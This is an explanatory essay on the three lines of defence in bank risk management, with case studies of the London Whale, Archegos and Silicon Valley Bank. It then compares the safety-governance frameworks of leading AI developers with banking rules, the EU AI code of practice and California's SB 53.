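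This goal is dangerous when the bank measures risk badly. In the earlier UBS example, a $10 billion holding of super-senior CDOs had a value at risk (VaR) of only $4.7 million. If it earned 0.1% a year after funding costs, it would make $10 million, or about $2.10 per dollar of VaR. A share portfolio that made $20 million with a VaR of $20 million would earn $1 per dollar of VaR. A CRO who trusted these figures and wanted the best risk-adjusted return would tell the bank to buy more CDOs.

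The second reason is moral licensing, the tendency of people to feel freer to misbehave after doing something responsible. Once a bank had a CRO, other managers may have worried less about risk.

Pernell and colleagues' finding could also reflect reverse causation, because a bank that planned to trade more derivatives had a good reason to hire a CRO. Ellul and Yerramilli's data fit this explanation, since banks with bigger derivatives businesses had higher scores the next year. But a bank whose derivatives business grew didn't then raise its score, which suggests that the kind of bank that trades derivatives also tends to have a strong risk function. Banks can also use derivatives to hedge, which reduces risk, so a bank with larger holdings isn't always riskier.

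Berg's results count against moral licensing, at least for mortgages. Defaults on riskier loans fell sharply when a risk manager checked them, even though the check could have made loan officers careless. The results don't count against the first mechanism, because Berg's risk managers had fixed pay and were there to limit defaults, whereas the CROs Pernell describes wanted the bank to take as much risk as it was allowed.

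### When the law required a CRO

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the law behind Regulation YY, let researchers study risk functions that banks had not chosen for themselves. Some banks already had a risk committee and a CRO, while others had to add them. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared how risk changed in the two groups between 2005 and 2015.

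Risk fell at both groups of banks after the law passed, but adding a risk committee had no consistent effect on it. Banks just above the $10 billion threshold for needing a committee were about as risky as banks just below it. The four banks that had to appoint a CRO appeared to become riskier than the others, with share prices that moved about 23% more from day to day.

That last result is probably misleading. Risk had risen more during the crisis at the banks that already had CROs, so it had further to fall afterwards, which made the four banks look worse by comparison. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the increase was no longer significant.

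The lack of any benefit isn't conclusive either, because only 14 banks had to add a risk committee and only four had to add a CRO. A study this small could easily miss a reduction in risk of 5% or 13%, the sizes Ellul and Yerramilli found.

The two studies may not conflict. By Ellul and Yerramilli's broad definition, 96% of banks already had a CRO in 2006, so their crisis results mostly reflect the CRO's rank and pay and the quality of the risk committee. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether having a CRO or a risk committee at all made a difference. A bank that adds either one only because the law requires it may give it little power. A 2015 study by Hines and Peters, which Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite, concluded that the risk committees financial institutions had set up voluntarily were largely symbolic.

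### Ordinary losses and rare disasters

Berg could measure the effect of approval because about 3% of the bank's mortgages defaulted within two years, which gave him hundreds of defaults to compare. Large banks collapse too rarely to give researchers a sample of that size.

The studies of whole banks mostly use share prices, which reflect only the risks that investors know about. In a study that ended in 2006, a bank that sold insurance against rare events might have ranked among the safest. Share prices also can't fall below zero, so they don't show how much a failed bank costs its depositors or taxpayers.

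Counting failures would avoid this, but too few banks fail. Suppose a strong risk function halves a bank's chance of failing, from 1% a year to 0.5%. Ellul and Yerramilli's data cover about 1,000 bank-years (a bank-year is one bank observed for one year). If half came from banks with strong risk functions, we would expect about 2.5 failures in that half and 5 in the other. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small.

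Banks tend to fail together, so adding more crises to the data would help more than adding more banks. The years from 1995 to 2010 contain only one severe American banking crisis.

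## Why have banks with three lines still suffered large failures?

JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012, Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when a single client defaulted in 2021, and Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) collapsed in 2023. All of them had three lines of defence, and at each bank staff had measured the risk months earlier and found that it exceeded the bank's own limits.

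A bank that has broken a limit can cut the position, raise the limit or change how it measures the risk. Only cutting the position makes the bank safer, and these three banks mostly chose the other options. Critics of the three lines model say it encourages this because everyone can assume that someone else is dealing with the risk. Defenders say the banks staffed the lines badly and gave risk officers too little standing. The cases mostly support the defenders' view, although at Credit Suisse the division of responsibility was itself part of the problem.

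### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits, mostly in fairly safe bonds. A small team in London also traded credit derivatives, which gain or lose value as companies become more likely to default. The team's positions grew so big that rival traders nicknamed one of its members, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale. According to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the derivatives portfolio tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012, measured by the amount of debt the contracts covered. It lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

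The office broke its risk limits more than 330 times between January and April 2012. In January it pushed the whole bank over its value at risk (VaR) limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Senior executives, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, raised the limit to $140 million for the rest of the month, while the office waited for approval of a new VaR model. When the new model took effect on 30 January, the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The traders hadn't sold anything to lower it, and they kept adding to their positions.

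JPMorgan's own investigators later found a mistake in the new model. Staff ran it on a series of spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One spreadsheet measured how far a rate had moved by dividing the change by the sum of the old and new rates, when it should have divided by their average. If a rate goes from 4% to 6%, the change is 2 points and the average is 5, so the rate has moved by 40%. Dividing by the sum, 10, gives 20%. The mistake halved the measured movements, which made the portfolio look less volatile than it was.

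A different model, which JPMorgan used to calculate one of its capital requirements, produced a much better warning. In late February, it estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a year. Peter Weiland, the office's senior market risk manager, wrote that the numbers looked "like garbage". The eventual loss matched the estimate almost exactly, though that was partly luck.

So the bank accepted a model that halved its measured risk, and its risk staff dismissed one that produced an alarming result. This can happen without dishonesty, because people look for mistakes in results that surprise them, and a large number surprises someone who has seen small ones for years. A bank that investigates only surprisingly large numbers will keep the errors that make risk look small.

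The office's risk staff were also in a weak position to object. For years, their most senior manager had reported to Ina Drew, who ran the office and whose results depended on its trades. The office got its own chief risk officer only in early 2012, and JPMorgan chose someone with little experience in risk management. Finance staff who should have checked the traders' valuations accepted prices that overstated the portfolio's value, and the bank later cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million.

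Internal audit criticised the office's valuation checks and its use of unapproved models on 30 March 2012, a week after Drew had told the traders to stop trading. The OCC (2013) judged that JPMorgan's auditing of this trading was not effective. But according to the Senate subcommittee, the OCC itself had received reports of the limit breaches and hadn't investigated them. The OCC later fined JPMorgan. According to the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the SEC also fined the bank $200 million each, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined it about $220 million.

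### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager whose fund had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012. It bet on shares through swaps with several banks. In these swaps, the client receives any gains on some shares and pays any losses, without owning the shares. The bank buys the shares, so its gains and losses cancel out as long as the client pays. If the price falls and the client can't pay, the bank is left with shares that have lost value. To protect itself, the bank takes a deposit at the start, called initial margin.

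In 2019 Credit Suisse cut the standard margin on Archegos's swaps to 7.5%, from an average of 20%. It also fixed the margin in dollars for the life of each swap. On a $100 million swap, Archegos would put up $7.5 million. If the shares doubled, the bank would still hold $7.5 million, only 3.75% of a $200 million position. If Archegos then defaulted and the bank had to sell the shares for 20% less, the margin would cover only $7.5 million of the $40 million loss.

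By early March 2021, Archegos's positions at Credit Suisse had grown to about $21 billion, compared with $5 billion for the next-largest client of the swaps business. When the main stocks behind those positions fell later that month, Archegos ran out of cash. Credit Suisse lost more than 340 times the $16 million in revenue it had earned from Archegos in 2020.

Credit Suisse's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate what had happened. The resulting *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) draws on more than 80 interviews and over 10 million documents and other data. Paul, Weiss found no fraud by the bank's staff and no gap in the design of its controls. The bank's systems had identified the risk, but the people who saw the results didn't act on them.

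#### The business

The unit that dealt with Archegos, Prime Services, had its own risk team, separate from the bank's independent risk function. When the team's head died unexpectedly in February 2020, executives gave the job to a marketing executive who had looked after Archegos for years, had never worked in risk and remained the bank's main contact with the client. Traders relied on the risk team and told Paul, Weiss that credit risk wasn't their own responsibility. Neither co-head of Prime Services believed he was in charge of the American swaps business, and they had let the unit's risk committee meetings lapse.

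The business could have spent about $150,000 on a software change that recalculated margin as share prices rose, but nobody funded it. Archegos would also have had to agree to the new margin terms.

#### The risk function

Credit risk managers, who were independent of the business, set a $250 million limit on what the bank could lose on Archegos in a stress test. The table shows how the bank responded as Archegos broke this and other limits.

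| When | Archegos's exposure | What Credit Suisse did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | $828 million against the $250 million limit | Discussed higher margins but didn't introduce the new system |
| September 2020 | Nearly twice the limit, even on a milder test | Used the milder test until February 2021 |
| October 2020 | About $800 million on another test, against a British subsidiary's ceiling of $400 million | Raised the ceiling to $900 million temporarily |
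| December 2020 | Still too high | Moved the swaps to a subsidiary with an $800 million ceiling, which Archegos broke at once |
| February 2021 | Still over the $250 million limit | Raised the limit to $500 million |

The last increase came just after the risk managers downgraded Archegos's credit rating. They also asked to raise a separate limit, on potential exposure, from $20 million to $50 million, although the bank's guidance allowed only $10 million for a client with that rating. Potential exposure is an estimate of what the bank could lose if a client defaulted, ignoring the most extreme 5% of outcomes. In August 2020, Archegos's potential exposure was almost $530 million.

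Staff had largely stopped believing this figure. Credit Suisse had changed the calculation in January 2020, and the new numbers were higher and volatile. Their doubts were reasonable, since the model was unreliable, but they could have kept trading restricted until someone had checked the figure. Instead, they disregarded the warning. At JPMorgan, by contrast, the doubtful model gave a lower number, and the bank used it straight away.

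Some junior risk staff did object. The analyst who covered Archegos complained to a supervisor that the business's risk team was "run by a salesperson learning the role". In February 2021 the risk function wanted Archegos to put up another $1 billion. The business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". It asked Archegos for $750 million instead and accepted $500 million, most of which Archegos already kept at the bank.

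That month, software engineers told the head of the business's risk team that Archegos would owe another $3 billion if its swaps followed the margin rules that already covered its ordinary borrowing. Paul, Weiss found no evidence that the risk function received this figure. The business prepared a less demanding proposal, worth about $1.3 billion, which Archegos ignored. The extra $3 billion would have covered more than half of the eventual loss, if Archegos had been willing to pay it. Paul, Weiss declined to estimate how much earlier action would have saved.

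#### The committee

A new Credit Suisse committee of senior business and risk executives, co-chaired by the investment bank's CRO, discussed Archegos in September 2020. It set no deadline for ending the breaches and didn't discuss Archegos again for almost six months. On 8 March 2021 it decided to ask for $250 million if Archegos made no progress on the new margin rules within about a week. Nobody could later remember where that figure came from, and the bank never collected the money. Between 11 and 19 March, business and risk staff approved payments of $2.4 billion to Archegos. The bank owed this money because Archegos's share positions had gained value, but it could have demanded more margin at three days' notice.

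The committee was supposed to refer a case upwards only if its members disagreed. They described their meetings as "collegial", and one said that the committee had no "teeth". Because the risk officers on it went along with the business, there was no disagreement to refer. The group's CRO and the head of the investment bank both recalled first hearing about Archegos on 24 March, two days before the bank declared it in default. The OCC's heightened standards have a similar weakness. They require risk managers to tell the board when they disagree with the chief executive, which can't help when the risk managers have already given in.

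#### The auditors

Credit Suisse had lost $214 million in March 2020 when another hedge fund, Malachite, defaulted. Before Archegos defaulted, the bank's internal auditors had found that staff paid too little attention to Malachite's limit breaches, that fixed margins left the bank exposed, and that nobody used the right to demand more margin. All three problems recurred with Archegos, and the same risk analyst covered both clients.

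In response to the Malachite review, Credit Suisse created the committee, planned more audits and looked for similar clients in the business that had dealt with Malachite. The auditors had found the right causes, but managers looked for them in too small a part of the bank. The search didn't cover Archegos, which was a client of a different business and whose swaps the bank considered simpler.

The board commissioned this investigation into its own bank, which is a reason to be cautious about the findings on what the bank's leaders knew. The Risk.net article *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* points out that US rules require a swap dealer's board or chief executive to review quarterly reports on its risks, a duty that Paul, Weiss didn't discuss. The bank's chief financial officer was also chief executive of the two British subsidiaries that held the Archegos trades.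 It isn't known who at the bank was responsible for the reports.

### Silicon Valley Bank

SVB took deposits mainly from technology start-ups. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, to over $200 billion, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low. When rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value because new ones paid more. By the end of the year, the bonds that SVB planned to hold until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed, a shortfall nearly as large as its $16 billion of equity. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

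Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of SVB's failure. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed SVB's board and managers for failing to manage the bank's risks. It also blamed its own supervisors, who had underestimated how vulnerable the bank was and hadn't done enough about the weaknesses they did find.

#### How an assumption reduced the measured risk

Banks can measure interest-rate risk by estimating how much a rise in rates would reduce the economic value of their equity, meaning the value of their assets minus what they owe. SVB had repeatedly broken its limits on this measure since 2017. In April 2022 its managers changed their assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits at the bank, which lowered the measured risk without any change in the bonds it held.

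The assumption matters because deposits that pay almost no interest are worth more to a bank when rates rise. If the bank would otherwise have to borrow at 4%, keeping those deposits saves it more money, so the model counts them as a smaller liability. The longer customers are expected to stay, the more this gain offsets the loss on the bonds.

Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, owes $90 to depositors and has $10 of equity. Its assets lose 5% of their value when interest rates rise by one percentage point.

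| Assumed life of deposits | Loss on assets | Offset from deposits | Fall in equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $5.00 | $3.60 | 14% |
| 2 years | $5.00 | $1.80 | 32% |
| Customers leave at once | $5.00 | None | 50% |

If this bank had a limit of 20%, it could get back under it by assuming that deposits stay for four years instead of two. Barr's review found little support for SVB's longer assumption. About 94% of SVB's deposits were above the insured amount, so its customers had an unusually strong reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. SVB also failed some tests of whether it could survive a run and then eased their assumptions, and it dropped hedges that would have protected it against rising rates.

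#### Would a CRO have made a difference?

SVB had no working CRO for about eight months of this period. Laura Izurieta stopped working as CRO in April 2022 and left the bank in October, and Kim Olson replaced her in December, according to Insurance Journal's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus in Fed Probe* (2023). Regulation YY required SVB to have a CRO, but the OCC's heightened standards didn't apply, because SVB was a state-chartered bank that the Federal Reserve supervised.

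SVB bought most of its long-term bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it had a CRO, so the vacancy can't explain why it owned so many. The vacancy may help explain why SVB didn't reduce the risk as rates rose through 2022. It could still have sold bonds or bought protection at a painful but bearable cost, but it had nobody in the top risk job to press for this. A new CRO might not have persuaded the executives, though, because their pay didn't depend on controlling risk.

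SVB's internal auditors didn't make up for the gap. In May 2022 the Federal Reserve's examiners issued three urgent findings, about the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit. So ten months before the bank failed, its supervisors knew that all of its internal checks were weak.

#### Slow supervisors

In August 2022 the supervisors began preparing an agreement that would have committed SVB to fixing its weaknesses, but they hadn't finished it when the bank failed. They also planned a formal finding on its interest-rate models but never issued it. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

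Barr partly blamed a shift in supervisory policy that had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, the anonymous banking blogger bankregblog considered these conclusions the most interesting in the review but also the vaguest. It is hard to show that a change in tone delayed a particular decision.

Jeremy Newell, a banking lawyer, thought supervisors spent too much time on processes. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), he likened the examiners' work to management consulting and argued that tougher supervision wouldn't help unless they concentrated on core financial risks. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended a balanced approach to supervision that looks at both forward-looking risks and financial indicators.

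The explanations are compatible. The findings about SVB's governance were correct, but a bank with 31 problems to fix can spend months on the easy ones. A demand to hedge the bonds by a fixed date would have been more useful than most of those findings.

### Did the model blur who was responsible?

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated HBOS, also criticised the three lines model itself. In its final report, *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), it concluded that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It said that responsibilities had become blurred, accountability had been diluted, and control staff lacked the status to challenge the front line. It also thought that in much of the system, people had come to follow a process without using their judgement.

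More checks can make a bank less safe. Suppose one careful checker misses 20% of bad trades. Three equally careful checkers working independently would miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if each relaxes because the other two are there, and misses 60%, together they miss 0.6³, or 21.6%, which is slightly worse than one careful checker alone. The result is worse still if all three rely on the same faulty VaR model, because they will tend to miss the same trades.

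The Archegos case showed a false sense of security very similar to the one the Commission had described eight years earlier. The traders left credit risk to the team inside the business, and the independent risk managers accepted that team's plans. Members of the oversight committee were reassured to hear that both groups had agreed what to do. Paul, Weiss concluded that the committee made people feel they didn't need to take the matter further.

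The Commission's point about blurred responsibility fits the other two cases less well. It was clear that Drew's office was responsible for the Whale trades and that SVB's managers had chosen its bonds. Both groups took too much risk, and the risk function at each bank didn't stop them. The Commission's point about status explains these failures better.

Extra checks don't always make people careless. In the mortgages Berg studied, defaults fell sharply once loans needed approval from a risk manager, who could refuse them. At Credit Suisse, risk managers set limits, but breaking one led to a discussion, during which Archegos kept trading. A check may encourage care when it can block a decision and complacency when it can't. That would explain both cases, though one mortgage study and one disaster aren't enough to establish it.

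Credit Suisse also provides a clear example of box-ticking. In 2018 the bank reviewed whether dealing with Hwang could harm its reputation. Staff attached some of the same documents that Archegos had supplied for a 2015 review, and the bank approved the relationship again without conditions. The review met the requirement, but Paul, Weiss found no sign that anyone had thought seriously about the question.

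Howard Davies, a former head of Britain's FSA, and Maria Zhivitskaya raised the same doubt in their 2018 article on the model, asking in the subtitle whether it is a robust framework or "just lines in the sand". The second description fairly fits Archegos's $250 million limit.

### Would it help to move the risk managers?

Clifford Rossi argues in *Is the Three Lines of Defense Paradigm Dead?* (2024) that the model turns risk managers into a second set of auditors. He held senior risk jobs in the first and second lines at large banks, including Citigroup, before becoming an academic. In his account, the second line spends its time checking other people's paperwork, learns about risks late and gradually loses its expertise. Either the business comes to resent the second line, or the second line becomes too deferential to the business, as he says happened at Wells Fargo when staff were mis-selling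 products.

At Credit Suisse, the independent risk managers could see the total size of a client's portfolio but not the individual positions. They received verified figures on limit breaches only once a month, and had to ask the business to run any special stress test. They also deferred to the business. When they asked for a higher limit in October 2020, they made an argument one would expect from the sales team, telling a colleague that a sudden margin increase could do "irreversible damage to the client relationship".

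The three lines model does not require a risk function to work with monthly data. Credit Suisse built a separate risk function but did not give it the information it needed.

Rossi proposes that every risk team inside a business should report to the CRO, who would still report to the board's risk committee. Compliance would move to the third line, alongside internal audit. His plan would have been an improvement at both Credit Suisse and JPMorgan. At Credit Suisse, the business would have found it harder to put one of its own marketing executives in charge of the team that set Archegos's margins. At JPMorgan, Weiland would have answered to the bank's CRO instead of to Drew.

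A larger and more powerful risk function might not have been enough to prevent these failures. The Credit Suisse staff who asked for higher limits for Archegos already worked in the independent risk function. A bigger risk department could also give traders another reason to think that risk was somebody else's job. At SVB, the extra authority would have gone to a chief risk officer post that was vacant. Moving compliance beside internal audit would also require auditors to judge the work of close colleagues.

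When the Institute of Internal Auditors revised the model in 2020, it dropped "of defence" from the name, allowed firms to blend first- and second-line roles, and put more emphasis on cooperation between the two lines. It kept internal audit independent of management. The revision also gave more attention to the board's responsibilities, which is welcome because the boards of SVB and Credit Suisse both failed to control the risk in time.

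At Credit Suisse, however, the business and the risk function did cooperate. They had agreed on a plan before they presented Archegos to the committee together, but the plan was too weak. More cooperation would help at a bank like the one Rossi describes, where staff in different lines have stopped talking to each other, but it would do harm where risk managers already find it hard to say no.

### Would a fourth line help?

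In *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions*, Arndorfer and Minto (2015) propose making external auditors and supervisors a fourth line of defence that shares information more closely with internal audit. Their paper appeared in a series from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, but the views are their own. RENFORCE Blog (2016) explains that external auditors and supervisors would become part of the bank's internal control system, which could make the whole system more reliable.

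A bank's chief executive can't fire people outside the bank or cut their pay, an advantage that no internal reform can provide. Sharing information might also have helped with Archegos. Its swaps were spread across several banks, and Credit Suisse's risk managers knew only that Archegos held similar positions elsewhere. A supervisor who could see all the banks' positions would have known that the banks might all have to sell the same shares at once.

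SVB is the hardest case for this proposal because its supervisors had already done what a fourth line is meant to do. They had found weaknesses in the board, the risk function and internal audit, but then moved too slowly. At JPMorgan, the OCC had the breach reports and didn't follow them up. In both cases the supervisors failed in much the same way as people inside the banks, by not acting on the information they had.

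Calling supervisors a line of defence could also dilute accountability further. A bank's directors might relax if they saw the supervisor as part of their own controls, and a supervisor who had helped to run those controls would find it awkward to condemn them. American supervisors are now relying more on internal auditors, as the Federal Reserve's new principles require. If the auditors also relied on the supervisors, each could treat the other's silence as evidence that nothing was wrong.

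### Were the lines just badly staffed?

Daisley and colleagues argue that the foundations of the three lines model are sound, but that many firms adopt it half-heartedly and get poor results, which then seem to confirm that it doesn't work. They advise financial firms for a living, so they have an interest in arguing that the remedy is to apply the model properly.

All three cases offer plenty of evidence of poor staffing. At Credit Suisse, experienced people had left both the business's risk team and the risk function, and cheaper junior staff had replaced them, which one witness called "juniorization". Thomas Gottstein, the chief executive, accepted that the lost experience had contributed to the failure, but told reporters it was "certainly not the only one or the main one" of the causes (Fortune, 2021). He had run the bank during these staffing changes, so he had a reason to play them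 down. JPMorgan put an inexperienced risk officer in charge of checking a huge portfolio, and SVB went months without a CRO.

This defence of the model can explain any failure, because it treats every success of a bank with three lines as evidence for the model and every collapse as a case of applying it badly. Testing this defence would require banks that used the same model and faced the same danger but differed in how well they had staffed and equipped their lines.

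Archegos allows a rough comparison, because it had similar positions at several large banks that all used some form of three lines. Other banks charged Archegos higher margins and adjusted them as its positions changed, while only Credit Suisse kept them fixed. Deutsche Bank came through with its reputation intact, according to Fortune, while Nomura lost nearly $3 billion. The banks' shared basic structure can't explain these differences, which supports defenders of the three lines. However, the banks also differed in how much they traded with Archegos and how quickly they sold, and some of that was luck.

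JPMorgan's London Whale losses are partial evidence that the three lines model is very difficult to apply properly. The bank had one of the highest scores on Ellul and Yerramilli's risk management index just before the 2008 crisis, and it came through that crisis better than most of its rivals, yet it let an important office run with very weak controls. But the index measured the CRO and risk committee at the top of the company, and the failure happened in a single office. JPMorgan also earned a record profit of about $21 billion in 2012, so the losses never threatened its survival. The model is meant to keep a bank within the risks it can bear, and by that standard this was a much smaller failure than SVB's.

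Like the 2008 failures, these three disasters are a biased sample, so they can show how the model fails but not how often.

After the default, Credit Suisse set strict time limits for ending breaches, capped its exposure to each client and made minimum margins compulsory. Paul, Weiss advised it to "treat limits as limits". These changes don't alter the three lines, but they make it harder for a committee to discuss a breach for months while the position grows. Fixed rules also have a drawback, because a bank that must sell by a certain date may have to do so in a panic and at a very low price. Credit Suisse had little time to find out whether the changes worked before the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take it over in March 2023, less than two weeks after SVB failed.

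## What internal checks do leading AI developers have now?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test new models for dangerous abilities and have senior people review the results. At a large American national bank, the chief executive can't fire the CRO without the board's approval, but the three companies' published frameworks don't give their reviewers this protection. The frameworks also don't describe an internal audit function that tests the safety work. An EU code that all three companies signed calls for something close to the three lines of defence, while American state laws have so far mostly required disclosure.

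### Who decides on a release

Each company has a framework that lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and the precautions each one requires. The most recent is version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026. The table compares it with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
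|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) | Chief executive or a delegate | Internal councils approve the response to a dangerous ability; who makes the final decision is not public |
| Who evaluates the danger | In-house experts | In-house experts, then a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff | In-house experts |
| Who receives the findings | Chief executive and RSO | The advisory group, then the chief executive | The councils |
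| Who can remove the main reviewers | Not public | Not public, but company leaders appoint the advisory group | Not public |
| What the board or trust receives | Risk reports, usually after approval, and quarterly updates on possible violations | Whatever its safety committee asks for | Not public |
| Internal audit of safety work | Regular internal review by unnamed reviewers | Not public | Alphabet, the parent company, has internal auditors; whether they cover model safety is not public |

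OpenAI's advisory group can only make recommendations. The chief executive can accept the remaining risk and release the model, but the board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and the board can reverse it. Since OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. Its members are outside management and can halt a release even if the model is within the framework's thresholds. But like a bank's directors, they depend on the company's staff to tell them when a release is worth stopping.

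Google DeepMind's councils are closer to management. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, leads its AGI Safety Council, and the chief operating officer co-chairs another council. The framework names these councils as examples of bodies that might approve a response, so it doesn't commit the company to using any particular one.

### Anthropic's risk officer

Anthropic has published the most detail about its internal checks. Every three to six months, its experts draft a Risk Report on the models it has released and the most capable ones it uses internally. Colleagues review the draft for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors, receive the report, the decision and the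 reviewers' comments from them only after that.

The RSO also approves individual decisions to develop or deploy a model, which is more power than most banking rules give a CRO. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree. Its governance section doesn't specify who appoints the RSO, who can remove them or who sets their pay. In the earlier example, the threat of dismissal was enough to make a risk officer on fixed pay approve the losing bet.

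Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves decisions under the Responsible Scaling Policy, proposes changes to it, interprets it, makes sure it has enough resources and receives reports of violations. A bank would split these jobs between the risk function and internal audit, so that nobody judged the results of their own decisions. Anthropic partly addresses this conflict by letting staff report violations to other people, including at least one executive who doesn't answer to the RSO. Complaints about the RSO can go to a board member.

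In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. A founder is harder to push out than Paul Moore was at HBOS, and understands the models far better than most bank risk officers understand a complicated trade. But a chief scientist who approves models is checking research he helps lead. A founder's shares also gain value as the company grows, much as the risk officer's 1% bonus did in the earlier example.

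Timing is another weakness. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after finding that a model in internal use poses significantly more risk than those it has already analysed publicly, and its staff may be using the model in the meantime. The August report has a section on reviewing models before internal use, so the published analysis isn't the only check, but the board still gets most of its regular information from reports written after the event.

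### What the board and the Trust can do

Anthropic's board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report themselves when "marginal risk" plays a major part in the decision to proceed. The marginal-risk argument is that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, the reports also let Anthropic signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptable, even if Anthropic itself proceeds.

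In effect, Anthropic's risk appetite depends on what its competitors do. Its earlier policy promised to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. A bank supervisor would worry about a bank that raised its risk limits because its rivals had. But Anthropic's argument is stronger than the bank's would be, because a bank can protect its own depositors by being cautious, while an AI developer's caution can't protect anyone from a competitor's model.

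Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Trust. This is a clearer rule than Lehman had for its risk limits. The company issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. Frequent revision makes sense when the technology moves this fast, but it also means that a model may never be held to the threshold its developers had in mind when they began training it.

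Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is weaker than its formal powers suggest. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), explains that the Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, but that one of those four seats was vacant in early October. If the three directors the Trust had chosen voted together against the other three, the chief executive would break the tie. The agreement that governs the Trust isn't public.

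Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public and filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders will keep control through a special class of share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the final internal check on the chief executive will depend on his co-founders and staff.

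### Does anyone audit the safety work?

Anthropic promises a regular internal review of how it applies the policy but doesn't say who does the review or whom they report to. It also commissions an outside firm about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. Under the policy, this outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the firm could confirm that the RSO signed every report without checking whether the reports were right.

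According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen the use of its models for signs of weapons work, and revised an earlier risk rating for the worse. It hadn't noticed the gap at the time, and internal auditors are supposed to find lapses of this kind.

Anthropic has one safeguard that banks mostly lack. It shows the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted one to all staff with ordinary clearance. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns. With that many readers, the company would struggle to publish a misleading version without someone objecting. But these readers can only judge what is in the report, which wouldn't include a control that had stopped working without anyone noticing.

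A stock market listing will add some auditing. Listed American companies must have an audit committee, and the New York Stock Exchange also requires an internal audit function. But these rules mainly concern financial reporting, so a company could satisfy them without an auditor looking at a model evaluation.

### The EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), whose safety and security chapter divides responsibility for these risks into four parts.

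| Responsibility | Who should hold it | Nearest equivalent at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another independent body | The board's risk committee |
| Ownership | Executives in charge of research and products, and the managers under them | First line |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who isn't in charge of research or products, such as a chief risk officer | Second line |
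| Assurance | Someone such as a head of internal audit, with an audit function or equivalent | Third line |

The code uses the three lines model with different labels. Its clearest rule is that the person who owns a risk can't also monitor it. A chief scientist could own the risk but couldn't be the executive who monitors it, so Anthropic would need someone other than a Responsible Scaling Officer like Kaplan to monitor it.

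The code is much less specific than banking rules about independence. It calls for enough money, staff, computing power and information, and for incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. But it doesn't require the board to approve the risk executive's removal or pay, and it gives that executive no veto and no duty to report a disagreement with the chief executive. Companies that follow the arrangement in the table are presumed to have allocated responsibility properly, but they may try to satisfy the code in another way.

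Signatories must tell the EU's AI Office how they allocate responsibilities, but they only have to publish a summary of their framework where that is needed to deal with the risk. So some of the gaps in the table of the three companies may exist only because the information isn't public, and the AI Office may already know who holds the assurance role at each company. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

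### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they govern its use inside the company. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

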